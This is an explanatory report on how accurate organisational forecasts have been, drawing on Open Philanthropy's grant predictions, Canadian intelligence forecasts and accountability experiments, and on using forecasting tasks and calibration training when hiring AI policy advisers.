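The forecasts came from grant investigators, the staff who research a possible grant and write the document recommending it. The document had an optional section for predictions, and its instructions suggested scanning the draft for expectations or worries that could become forecasts. After the organisation approved a grant, staff copied the predictions into a database. The investigator later marked each one true, false or "not assessed", often when the grant came up for renewal. The database used these marks to draw a calibration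 chart for each investigator and each team.

By 16 March 2022 the database held 2,850 predictions.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Came true | 382 |
| Did not come true | 361 |
| Due, but marked "not assessed" | 115 |
| Due, but not yet marked | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |

In all, 1,345 predictions had come due, and staff had scored 743 of them as true or false. These had an average Brier score of 0.217. Prieto splits the score into its three parts in the slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022):

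0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (discrimination) + 0.250 (uncertainty) = 0.217

The uncertainty is as high as it can be, because almost exactly half of the predictions came true. The investigators did 13% better than they would have by predicting 50% every time.

Miscalibration was small. The square root of 0.004 is about 0.06, so the stated probabilities were typically about 6 percentage points away from how often the events happened. Removing all of this error would improve the score only to 0.213, so calibration training could have done little to improve the organisation's overall score. It could still have helped individual investigators. Prieto notes that their calibration varied a lot, and in a combined chart one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence.

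Discrimination was weak, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.250. An investigator would do equally well by sorting predictions into two equal piles, "likely" and "unlikely", if 69% of the first and 31% of the second came true. Prieto passes on Muehlhauser's explanation that investigators rarely gathered much information for each question. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer on them would be worth it, given how much else investigators had to do.

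The results at each level of confidence were:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concludes that staff were well calibrated except at 90% and above, where they were overconfident. The evidence for overconfidence is eight predictions, five of which came true. All eight were above 90%, because forecasts of exactly 90% went into the band below, where the results were good. If all eight had been forecasts of 95%, a calibrated group would have got five or fewer right less than 1% of the time. But this was the worst of ten bands, which makes chance a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests, and eight predictions are too few to show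 how large the overconfidence is.

Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as shorter ones. Prieto suspects that investigators wrote long-range forecasts only when the question looked manageable, so the result doesn't show that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones.

### Reasons to doubt the score

The investigator who wrote a prediction usually also judged whether it came true, because the investigator was in touch with the grantee. Prieto acknowledges that people may have unknowingly chosen easy questions or judged ambiguous ones in their own favour. Some questions also depended on the organisation's own later choices, such as a forecast of an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. The investigator who made that forecast would normally write up the renewal.

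The 487 unmarked predictions could bias the published score, because many belonged to active grants awaiting a renewal decision and so weren't a random sample. If they had averaged 0.30, including them would have raised the overall score to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. Nothing suggests they were that bad, but the published score doesn't rule it out. Predictions without an end date create a separate bias, because staff could mark them true at any time but never false. Prieto says investigators were adding the missing dates.

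A forecast in a grant recommendation can double as an argument for the grant. An investigator who writes "85% chance that the grantee hits its first milestone" is informing the decision-maker and making the project look good. Nearly all of Prieto's published examples are forecasts of something going well, so if investigators inflated their forecasts to sell grants, events should have happened less often than predicted. Forecasts between 50% and 90%, which include most of the confident ones, show little sign of this, though generous judgments about whether events had happened could have hidden it.

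For comparison, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that scientists forecasting their own trials gave an average 72% chance of finishing on time, but 13% of the trials did. They gave an average 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, and 43% of the trials did. Their Brier score on finishing dates was 0.52, more than twice as bad as always saying 50%. Grant investigators may be more detached because they fund projects that other people run.

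GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar record at another grant-making organisation. GiveWell's researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had settled. They were slightly too pessimistic about events they thought unlikely and slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely. They also found that both they and the organisations GiveWell funds often underestimated how long things would take.

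GiveWell drew its main lesson from forecasts it could not resolve on time. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. Nobody had updated the estimate by then because there wasn't enough new data. A team that forecasts its own future analysis should therefore put the analysis in somebody's work plan, or choose an outcome that someone else will measure.

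### What staff made of the forecasts

Open Philanthropy had several reasons for recording forecasts besides improving accuracy. The people approving grants found numbers clearer than phrases such as "seems likely". Staff could also compare a grantee's results with the expectations they had written down. Where nobody could measure whether a grant had done any good, staff could still check whether what they expected had happened.

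According to Prieto's slides, some staff did not find writing predictions valuable, because the predictions were disconnected from decisions and precise questions tended to be less relevant. Prieto suggested that investigators might do better to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy. Forecasts also did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, according to the slides. Neither the slides nor the longer post describes a grant decision that a forecast changed.

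Having outsiders write and settle the questions would have addressed some of the weaknesses, but Prieto saw three obstacles. Grant documents are confidential, outsiders would need long conversations with busy investigators to understand them, and persistent requests for results could annoy grantees. Using a colleague from another team would avoid most of the confidentiality problem and some of the long conversations. Even if that colleague settled only a random tenth of the predictions, the organisation would learn whether investigators were judging their own predictions too generously.

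As of 2026, Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions about grants to test and refine their judgment. This statement appears, without new accuracy figures, on a page kept as a record of its Forecasting Fund, which closed in March.

### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. These probabilities did not appear in the finished reports. Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

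| | Open Philanthropy | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | 743 | 1,514 |
| Miscalibration | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Discrimination | 0.037 | 0.182 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.217 | 0.074 |

The Canadian analysts were worse calibrated than the grant investigators but scored far better, because they were much better at telling what would happen from what would not. Their discrimination was 76% of the maximum, against 15% at Open Philanthropy. Mandel and Barnes note that the best experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting reached about 20%.

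The analysts answered different questions from the grant investigators, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone. Some of the analysts' forecasts look easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. But easy questions don't explain the whole gap. When an event that happened is paired with one that didn't, both from the harder forecasts, the analysts gave the first a higher probability about 91% of the time. They also put more work into each forecast than the grant investigators did. They were specialists in their regions, and each forecast went through a manager and often other experts.

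About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and the main results exclude them. When Mandel and Barnes gave these forecasts partial marks and included them, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Open Philanthropy could have run the same check on its 115 unassessed predictions.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, so Mandel and Barnes tried a mechanical correction. They raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2 and rounded the result to the nearest point on the analysts' scale. A forecast of 75%, for example, has odds of 3 to 1. Raising these odds to the power of 2.2 gives about 11 to 1, or 92%, which rounds to 90%.

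| Analyst's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were already fairly well calibrated, so the Brier score could improve by at most about 0.014.

Other organisations should be careful about copying the correction. It turns 90% into certainty, which no analyst should claim about a foreign government's plans. Mandel and Barnes also measured the improvement on the same forecasts they had used to choose the correction, so the correction would probably improve new forecasts less. They warn that readers who already adjust for an agency's caution might correct the numbers a second time, and they advise other agencies to study their own records first. For example, Open Philanthropy's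 predictions between 70% and 80% came true 69% of the time, so the Canadian correction, which changes 75% to 90%, would have made them less accurate.

### Judging people on accuracy or on method

Mandel and Barnes suspect that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which fits that explanation. Scoring forecasts adds another kind of pressure, whose effect depends partly on what people are held accountable for.

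In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues compared three ways of judging forecasters during the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to three groups. The first group was judged only on accuracy and received Brier scores as questions settled. The second was judged only on method and received a monthly score, based half on habits such as updating often and linking to sources, and half on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning. The third was judged equally on accuracy and method. Participants could answer up to 137 questions over ten months.

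The scores in the table are for each group's average forecast, on the original, doubled Brier scale. The last column shows how often a written explanation led a reader to change their own forecast.

| Judged on | Brier score | Explanations that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Judging people on accuracy produced the most accurate forecasts, and by some measures this advantage grew during the year. The differences between individuals were smaller. People judged on method scored 0.018 worse than those judged on accuracy, and people judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

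People judged on their method wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the typical improvement was similar whichever group had written the explanation. A policy team needs colleagues to learn from one another, so it has good reason to both score forecasts and ask for written rationales. Individuals lost little or no accuracy when both were required.

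Chang and colleagues also report a score of 0.411 for people whom nobody held accountable, but these people were not randomly assigned to that condition and received no training. Training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since an untrained group judged on accuracy scored 0.269, about the same as the trained group. These similar scores are weaker evidence against training than they seem, because training mostly reduces noise, as Satopää and colleagues found, and averaging a whole group's forecasts already removes much of that noise.

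Several things limit what a policy team can conclude. The researchers tested only one way of judging method, and better guidelines might have improved the results. The people judged on method got scores only once a month, while the other two groups got accuracy scores about three times a month, so more frequent feedback may explain part of the gap. A team that settles ten questions a year would learn much more slowly than these forecasters did. AI policy may also be a poor setting for accountability of any kind. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgment on politically charged or highly random tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

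### How incentives produce hedging

The forecasters judged on accuracy had no reason to hedge, because they could expect the best Brier score by reporting what they believed. In most offices, people notice when a confident forecast fails, but soon think the outcome was obvious when it succeeds.

Suppose a director reprimands an adviser whenever something the adviser called at least 80% likely fails to happen. An adviser who believes that a bill has a 95% chance of passing runs a 5% risk of a reprimand by saying so, and no risk by saying 75%. Saying 75% worsens the adviser's expected Brier score from 0.048 to 0.088, but someone worried about a reprimand will accept that. The minister then receives a forecast 20 percentage points below what the adviser believes.

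Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame agencies both for false alarms and for missed threats. After missing an attack, an agency has a reason to raise all its probabilities, and after a false alarm it has a reason to lower them. Neither change helps it tell real threats from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers want rival political camps to agree on measures of accuracy in advance, so that an agency doesn't have to answer for each error separately.

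Scores can also distort forecasts if the organisation rewards them in the wrong way. A prize for the best score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, because taking risks can help someone who only wants to come first. Requiring everyone to score below 0.15 encourages them to choose easy questions. Open Philanthropy's investigators both chose and scored their own questions, which made Prieto "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it.

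A director can reduce hedging by reviewing a year's forecasts together and never asking about a single miss on its own. The director should point out underconfidence as readily as overconfidence, for example when an adviser's 75% predictions came true 95% of the time. Chang and colleagues' results support giving people scores and rankings, but don't show what would happen if a job or a bonus depended on them.

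### What AI governance organisations publish

No AI policy think tank or government AI institute appears to have published a record of its own staff's forecasts as detailed as Open Philanthropy's. The nearest thing is the archive of a public forecasting programme that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started as a pilot called Foretell. According to CSET, Foretell connected near-term events on technology and security with policymakers' larger questions. The programme then moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and RAND took it over in 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

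RAND has since ended the programme and left a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts, and the programme scored 298 of its 409 questions. The archive shows how each scored question settled and how the crowd's forecast changed over time, and it ranks forecasters under the usernames they chose. It contains plenty of evidence about the crowd but doesn't show how accurate RAND's own policy advice was.

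The rankings also need to be read with care, because in a 2024 snapshot of RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, seven of the top ten forecasters had answered only one question each. RAND (2024) gives a more useful comparison, reporting that a selected group of 50 "Pro Forecasters" consistently beat the crowd during the 2024 season.

RAND tried to use the forecasts in its research. A team studying whether China could make its own advanced chipmaking machines compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts, to inform proposals on American AI policy. RAND also hired six of the Pro Forecasters to mentor its analysts. But Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in an internal tournament, told RAND that he had not yet used the programme's forecasts directly in his research. He found the habit of breaking questions into parts more useful for designing studies.

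Confidentiality partly explains why some organisations don't publish their forecasting results, since a government institute can't disclose its forecasts about a company's unreleased model. It could still publish how many forecasts came due, how many it settled, and a table of results at each level of confidence. Open Philanthropy released all of this without identifying most of its grantees. The number left unsettled matters as much as the score, because it shows how many failures the score might leave out.

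## Forecasting tasks in hiring

Anyone who hires a policy adviser predicts that this applicant will do the job better than the others. Employers can bring explicit forecasts into the decision in three ways. They can ask applicants to make forecasts as part of a work test, a sample of the job's work that the employer grades. They can treat an applicant's public forecasting record as a credential, like a degree. Or the hiring panel can write down how well it expects each candidate to perform, and check a year later.

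### Who does this already

The clearest examples involve public track records, mostly for forecasting jobs. Before RAND closed its forecasting programme, it chose most of its paid "Pro Forecasters" for their past results on its own site. In its open call, *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, it also invited people who had ranked in the top 50 on a site such as Metaculus, and asked for proof of their accuracy and sample forecasts. A contract advert on Handshake, a jobs site, offers forecasters $105 to $140 an hour and lists a high leaderboard placement or a notable tournament record among its ideal qualifications.

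RAND found that its Pros beat the crowd in 2024, which suggests that track records are useful for choosing forecasters. But RAND also trained the Pros and paid them to update their forecasts regularly, so selection may explain only part of their advantage.

Work tests are common in AI governance hiring, but employers' public descriptions of them seldom mention forecasts. *Research Scholar*, an advert for one-year posts at the research organisation GovAI, lists a written application, a paid remote work test, two interviews and reference checks. METR lists take-home tests and an in-person trial. Some of these tests may include forecasts, but no AI governance employer appears to have published a scored record of its hiring panel's predictions, or results on whether applicants' forecasts predicted their job performance.

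### What predicts performance at work

Psychologists measure a selection method by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it ranks people perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated the average correlations from decades of studies in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the new figures with the old ones.

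| Method | Old estimate | New estimate | Low end of the new range | Better scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |

The correlation falls below the low end in about one setting in ten. The last column uses the new estimate to give the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would also do the job better. This assumes scores and performance both follow a bell curve. For work tests the chance is 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

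The estimates fell partly because of newer data and partly because earlier reviewers had overcorrected for the way hiring narrows the range of test scores. If an employer hires only people with high scores, the scores of its staff are bunched together, and the test looks less useful than it would among all applicants. Reviewers corrected for this by raising the correlations. But about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom employers had generally chosen on other grounds, so most of these studies needed little correction. Critics reply that bunching can matter in these studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only under conditions they consider implausible for the average study, such as when employers hired at most one applicant in ten using a method very similar to the one under study.

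Ability tests may be even weaker predictors in modern jobs. A review of 113 studies from this century found a correlation of 0.23 with job performance. Ability tests also produce the largest average gap between Black and white applicants of any method in the comparison. The gap is 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for structured interviews.

An employer can combine methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together would reach a validity of 0.61, and that leaving out the ability test would lower this only to 0.56. The averages cover many occupations, so they are a rough guide to hiring AI policy advisers, but they support asking every candidate the same job-related questions and grading the answers to a common standard.

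### Spotting good forecasters early

Researchers have been more successful at predicting who will forecast well. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 1,194 people a long set of reasoning tests and 36 forecasting questions about quantities that change over time. The correlation between test results and forecasting accuracy was 0.67.

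In a pilot with 170 people recruited through Facebook, the full set of tests took about 103 minutes, and scores on it correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. Scores on a 17-minute selection of the tests correlated at 0.61. One of the most informative tests measured "denominator neglect", the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number.

The Forecasting Research Institute has combined such tests with real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. An article of the same name in the newsletter *Telling the Future* describes an earlier version that explained more than 60%. The reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, and the real questions took a month or more to settle. An employer who has to decide within two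 weeks can therefore use only the reasoning tasks.

Even with the full test, a score cut-off is a poor way to choose the best forecasters. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would turn away a third of the superforecasters. Merkle and colleagues also found that most of their tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones.

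The correlations would probably be lower among applicants for a policy job, who tend to resemble one another more than people sampled from Facebook do. If applicants' test scores varied half as much as those in the larger study, the correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collected results from forecasting tournaments, where correlations for single ability tests ranged from 0.09 to 0.34.

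| What the employer looks at | Correlation with forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy, on other questions | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Consistency of probabilities with one another | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Closeness to the group's forecast, on other questions | about 0.44 |
| Use of comparison classes in written reasons | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 |

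The studies differ too much for small gaps in this table to mean anything, but past accuracy is clearly better evidence of forecasting skill than a degree. A good Brier score on a hundred questions is also better evidence than last year's profit on a betting site, because accuracy is more consistent over time. In the Good Judgment Project, people's accuracy rankings in one season correlated 0.37 to 0.44 with their rankings in the next. For profits in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.25.

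### From forecasting to policy work

None of these studies measured how well anyone did in a policy job. A test that predicts forecasting accuracy could be much worse at predicting job performance. For example, if forecasting accuracy correlated 0.3 with performance as an adviser, a test that correlated 0.67 with accuracy would correlate 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20 with performance, assuming it predicted performance only through accuracy. An unstructured interview predicts performance about as well.

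A forecasting test could miss much of what governance work involves. Some of GovAI's most impactful scholars, according to its advert, spent much of their time organising events, managing policy projects or starting organisations. Drafting a clause that a ministry's lawyers will accept isn't a forecasting problem either, nor is getting two hostile officials to agree on it.

There is still a good case for making a few forecasts a small part of the work test. Advisers have to predict the effects of policies, and a candidate writing an ordinary memo can avoid doing so with phrases such as "could improve compliance". Asking for a number with reasons shows whether the candidate has thought about how firms will react. It can also help candidates without impressive employers or degrees, since they can make a sound forecast from the same information as everyone else.

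### A two-hour task

An employer hiring an adviser on AI incident reporting could proceed like this:

1. List the predictions that the last person in the job had to make. If there were hardly any, leave forecasts out of the test.
2. Give each shortlisted candidate the same four-page briefing on a proposed reporting rule, and pay them for two hours. Ask for a one-page recommendation that includes six forecasts, with two sentences of reasons for each.
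3. Explain in plain words what a probability and a 90% range mean, and show a good answer to a different question. Candidates who have never used a forecasting site need this.
4. Ask mostly for quantities, such as how many incidents firms will report in the first year. Zhu (2024) found that short sets of yes-or-no questions ranked people inconsistently, while six questions about quantities could be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's test uses such questions, and Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, describe the format: five increasing estimates of one future quantity.
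5. Make three of the six forecasts a consistency check: the chance that at least 20 reports become public if the government adopts the rule, the chance if it doesn't, and the overall chance. A candidate who answers 60%, 25% and 70% has made a mistake whatever happens, because the overall chance must lie between the other two.
6. Hide the candidates' names and have two people grade every answer separately before anyone holds an interview.
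7. In the interview, change one fact and ask for a new forecast. If the rule now covers only firms with more than 1,000 staff, how many reports does the candidate expect, and why?

The outcomes of the forecasts will be known long after the employer has made an offer. Himmelstein (2021) calls this the cold start problem. The employer can work around it in three ways, each with a weakness.

Employers can ask obscure questions that are already settled, which lets them grade answers immediately. The employer describes a real case without names or dates, such as a data-breach law in a small country, and asks how many firms reported a breach in the law's first year. Candidates must answer under supervision, because they might find the case by searching for it. The employer should draw cases at random from a long list, because people who pick cases by hand tend to choose surprising ones, which penalise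 candidates who sensibly stay close to the base rate.

The employer can score candidates against a **strong group forecast**, which is the average of probabilities collected from several experienced forecasters before the test. If the group's average is 25% and a candidate answers 40%, the candidate's penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that chance in the outcomes adds error to ordinary scores, and this method removes it. In a study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, researchers compared pairs of forecasters this way on 30 questions. The forecaster in each pair who was closer to the group was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

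Scoring candidates by how close they come to a group forecast penalises anyone who knows something the group doesn't. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, 2024) describes a study in which people gave their own forecast and then predicted what average forecasters and superforecasters would say. An employer could ask candidates to do the same. A candidate who writes "I say 40%, most good forecasters will say 25%, and they haven't noticed that the rule exempts cloud providers" deserves further consideration. The employer should also keep the group forecast private, since candidates can copy a public one.

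**The reasoning.** Graders can mark the written reasons against a fixed scale:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | One similar past case | A rate from several similar cases |
| Other side | None | A general warning | The best reason the forecast may be wrong, and an adjustment for it |
| New evidence | None | "This could change" | A named event and the forecast it would lead to |
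| Use | The forecast has no bearing on the advice | The advice mentions the forecast | The candidate says what forecast would reverse the advice |

The first two rows have some support from the tournaments, and the last two are based on what an adviser's reader needs. Longer explanations were also associated with slightly better accuracy, but graders shouldn't reward length, because applicants can easily pad their answers. The Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment showed that good reasons are not proof of good forecasts.

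For most policy jobs, nearly all the marks should go to the reasoning and the consistency check. These resemble the job more closely than a numerical score does, and they don't depend on how a few events turned out.

### How much luck is in twenty questions

Some employers will want to rank candidates by Brier score anyway, perhaps using 20 settled questions. Gus, one of two hypothetical candidates, is truly the better forecaster by an average of 0.02 per question. The difference between their scores on any one question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 20 questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.2 / √20, or about 0.045. Gus's advantage is less than half of that, so Gus gets the better score only about 67% of the time.

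| Questions | Chance that the better forecaster scores better |
|---|---|
| 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 164 | 90% |

Adding candidates makes the best forecaster less likely to come first. If Gus competes with nine people who are each 0.02 worse, and everyone's errors are independent, he comes first on a 20-question test less than a quarter of the time.

A Brier score advantage of 0.02 is also about what the Good Judgment Project's short training achieved in its first year, so an employer who likes a candidate's drafting but not their score can teach some of the missing skill after hiring. A very bad score is more informative than a small gap between good ones. It can be a reason to look more closely at a candidate, but scores shouldn't decide who ranks first.

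### What can go wrong

An applicant can now get six respectable forecasts, with fluent reasons, from an AI model in seconds. Employers already see AI use in other parts of applications. GovAI's advert for a *Talent Systems Specialist*, a recruiting role, lists "contending with the proliferation of AI-assisted applications" among the duties. Obscure settled questions offer limited protection, because the outcomes may be in a model's training data. A supervised session is safer. Alternatively, an employer could allow AI tools, as the job itself probably does, and grade what the candidate adds, for example by giving everyone the same AI-written forecast and asking what is wrong with it. Changing a fact in the interview is useful in either case, since candidates who didn't do the thinking will struggle to revise their forecasts.

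A forecasting task can also reward familiarity with a subculture. Someone who has spent years on Metaculus knows to write "base rate" and to avoid 99%, while a former parliamentary clerk may reason just as well and write "this committee has passed two such bills in ten years". Graders should give both the same marks. Public track records raise a bigger problem, because building one takes months of spare time. An employer who requires a record will draw from a pool much like the Good Judgment Project's mostly male volunteers. RAND's open call had a second route for people with professional expertise in its topics and no forecasting experience. Employers who accept track records should offer a similar route and treat a missing record as neutral.

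Forecasting tasks also take up applicants' time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Student Research Assistant* advert, for a post paying $20 an hour for about 10 hours a week, describes a one-hour work test, a paid ten-hour test and up to three half-hour interviews, or up to 12.5 hours in total. MATS, an AI safety fellowship with about 120 places, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. Giving them all a half-hour forecasting task would have taken 1,100 hours, nearly all of it from people who weren't going to get a place. It is therefore better to ask for forecasts at the shortlist stage, as part of a test that the employer would have set anyway.

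That test still needs to mark drafting separately. Probability estimates can't show how well a candidate negotiates, but a 20-minute exercise can, with the candidate having to persuade an interviewer who plays a sceptical official.

### Predictions by the hiring panel

Panel members can forecast too. After the interviews but before any discussion, each one writes down the probability that a candidate would meet a fixed standard if hired. The standard might be that, twelve months after the candidate starts, two readers from outside the team judge at least two of their first four briefings good enough to send to a minister. The readers shouldn't know what the panel predicted, and neither should the new adviser's manager, who may give better projects to someone they expect to do well.

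MATS has done related work on its 2026 selection. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares an AI screener's recommendations with mentors' later rankings of applicants. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether applicants' earlier involvement in AI safety predicts which of them a mentor will rank. Both are useful for checking whether one stage of selection agrees with the next, but a mentor's ranking is another judgment about an applicant, so agreement with it doesn't show that the chosen fellows did better work.

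A panel that checks its forecasts against how its own hires perform will learn slowly. Four members who each assess five new advisers a year make 20 forecasts, but all four saw the same interviews. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the 20 forecasts provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The panel also never learns how rejected candidates would have done, so it can find out that it was too optimistic about the people it hired, but not that it was too harsh on those it rejected.

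Checking whether the work test predicts performance takes even longer. After six years and 30 hires, a test whose true correlation with performance is 0.33 could easily show an observed correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Organisations that hire for similar jobs could get an answer sooner by using the same test and twelve-month standard and pooling anonymised results. Until then, panel predictions are most useful on the day they are made, when panel members can use them to see where they disagree.

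## Whether training carries over to tasks that were not trained

An employer can teach a new adviser some calibration, but this is worth the time only if it improves the adviser's work. In *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a forum user asked Douglas Hubbard for published evidence that practice on trivia improves forecasts about anything else. Hubbard's firm sells the course that the Canadian intelligence analysts took. For studies, he referred the user to his own book, a Wikipedia page and *Superforecasting*. His book describes technology executives who predicted new technology more accurately after training.

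Psychologists use the word "transfer" for improvement on a task that was not trained. Near transfer is to a task similar to the trained one and far transfer is to a very different one, with no sharp line between them. The table lists tasks from nearest to farthest for an adviser who has practised on true/false trivia.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| New trivia questions | Fresh true/false statements about geography |
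| Another answer format or subject | 90% ranges, or questions about existing AI laws |
| Real forecasts | The chance that the European Commission opens proceedings by January |
| Other reasoning problems | Working out how likely a model is to be dangerous if it fails a test that gives many false alarms |
| Decisions at work | Choosing which bill to support, when nobody has mentioned probability or bias |

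### New questions, formats and subjects

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports an early test of whether calibration training generalises. In the first of two experiments, participants attended 11 sessions and made 200 probability assessments in each. According to *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), they answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. After every session, they saw a graph of their calibration, their Brier score and their overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing the results.

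Learners improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with only three sessions.

The training carried over less well to other tasks, improving calibration modestly on several related probability tasks and not at all on two others. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) describes the tasks where calibration improved as similar to the training and the other two as dissimilar. One explanation is that learners didn't connect the dissimilar tasks with what they had practised.

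Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the 24 people they had trained three months to a year later (*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, 1980). The test had 500 two-choice questions about populations, distances and historical dates. For comparison, 12 untrained people also took it, as did eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

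| | Untrained | Trained | Knew the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Right answers among those given 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people were still less confident than the untrained ones and better calibrated on the test as a whole, but 10 of the 15 were now underconfident.

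The last row shows how well people's confidence tracked the difficulty of the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the test into an easy half and a hard half before looking at anyone's answers. For example, a question comparing the populations of two cities is easy if they differ tenfold and hard if they are nearly equal. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the rise in average confidence from the hard half to the easy half by the rise in the share of right answers. Across all three groups, that share rose by nearly 24 points, so with a sensitivity of 0.30, confidence would rise by only about 7 points.

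Training had therefore made people less sure overall without making them better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test was about as hard as their training questions. They estimated that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right, compared with about 78% for untrained people.

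Together, these estimates and the sensitivity figures give a rough idea of how each group would do on easier or harder subjects, assuming confidence changes steadily with difficulty.

| Share of answers that are right | Average confidence, untrained | Average confidence, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 69% | 61% |
| 67% | 74% | 64% |
| 85% | 81% | 70% |

Training cuts the error from 14 points to 6 on the hardest subject but raises it from 4 points to 15 on the easiest. An adviser who is nearly always right about committee votes could therefore express confidence in those predictions less accurately after training.

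Babadimas and colleagues tested whether training carries over to a different subject when the answer format stays the same. They asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates for 80% ranges on general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. Twenty-five of them then received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. On a new general-knowledge test, the share of their ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59%.

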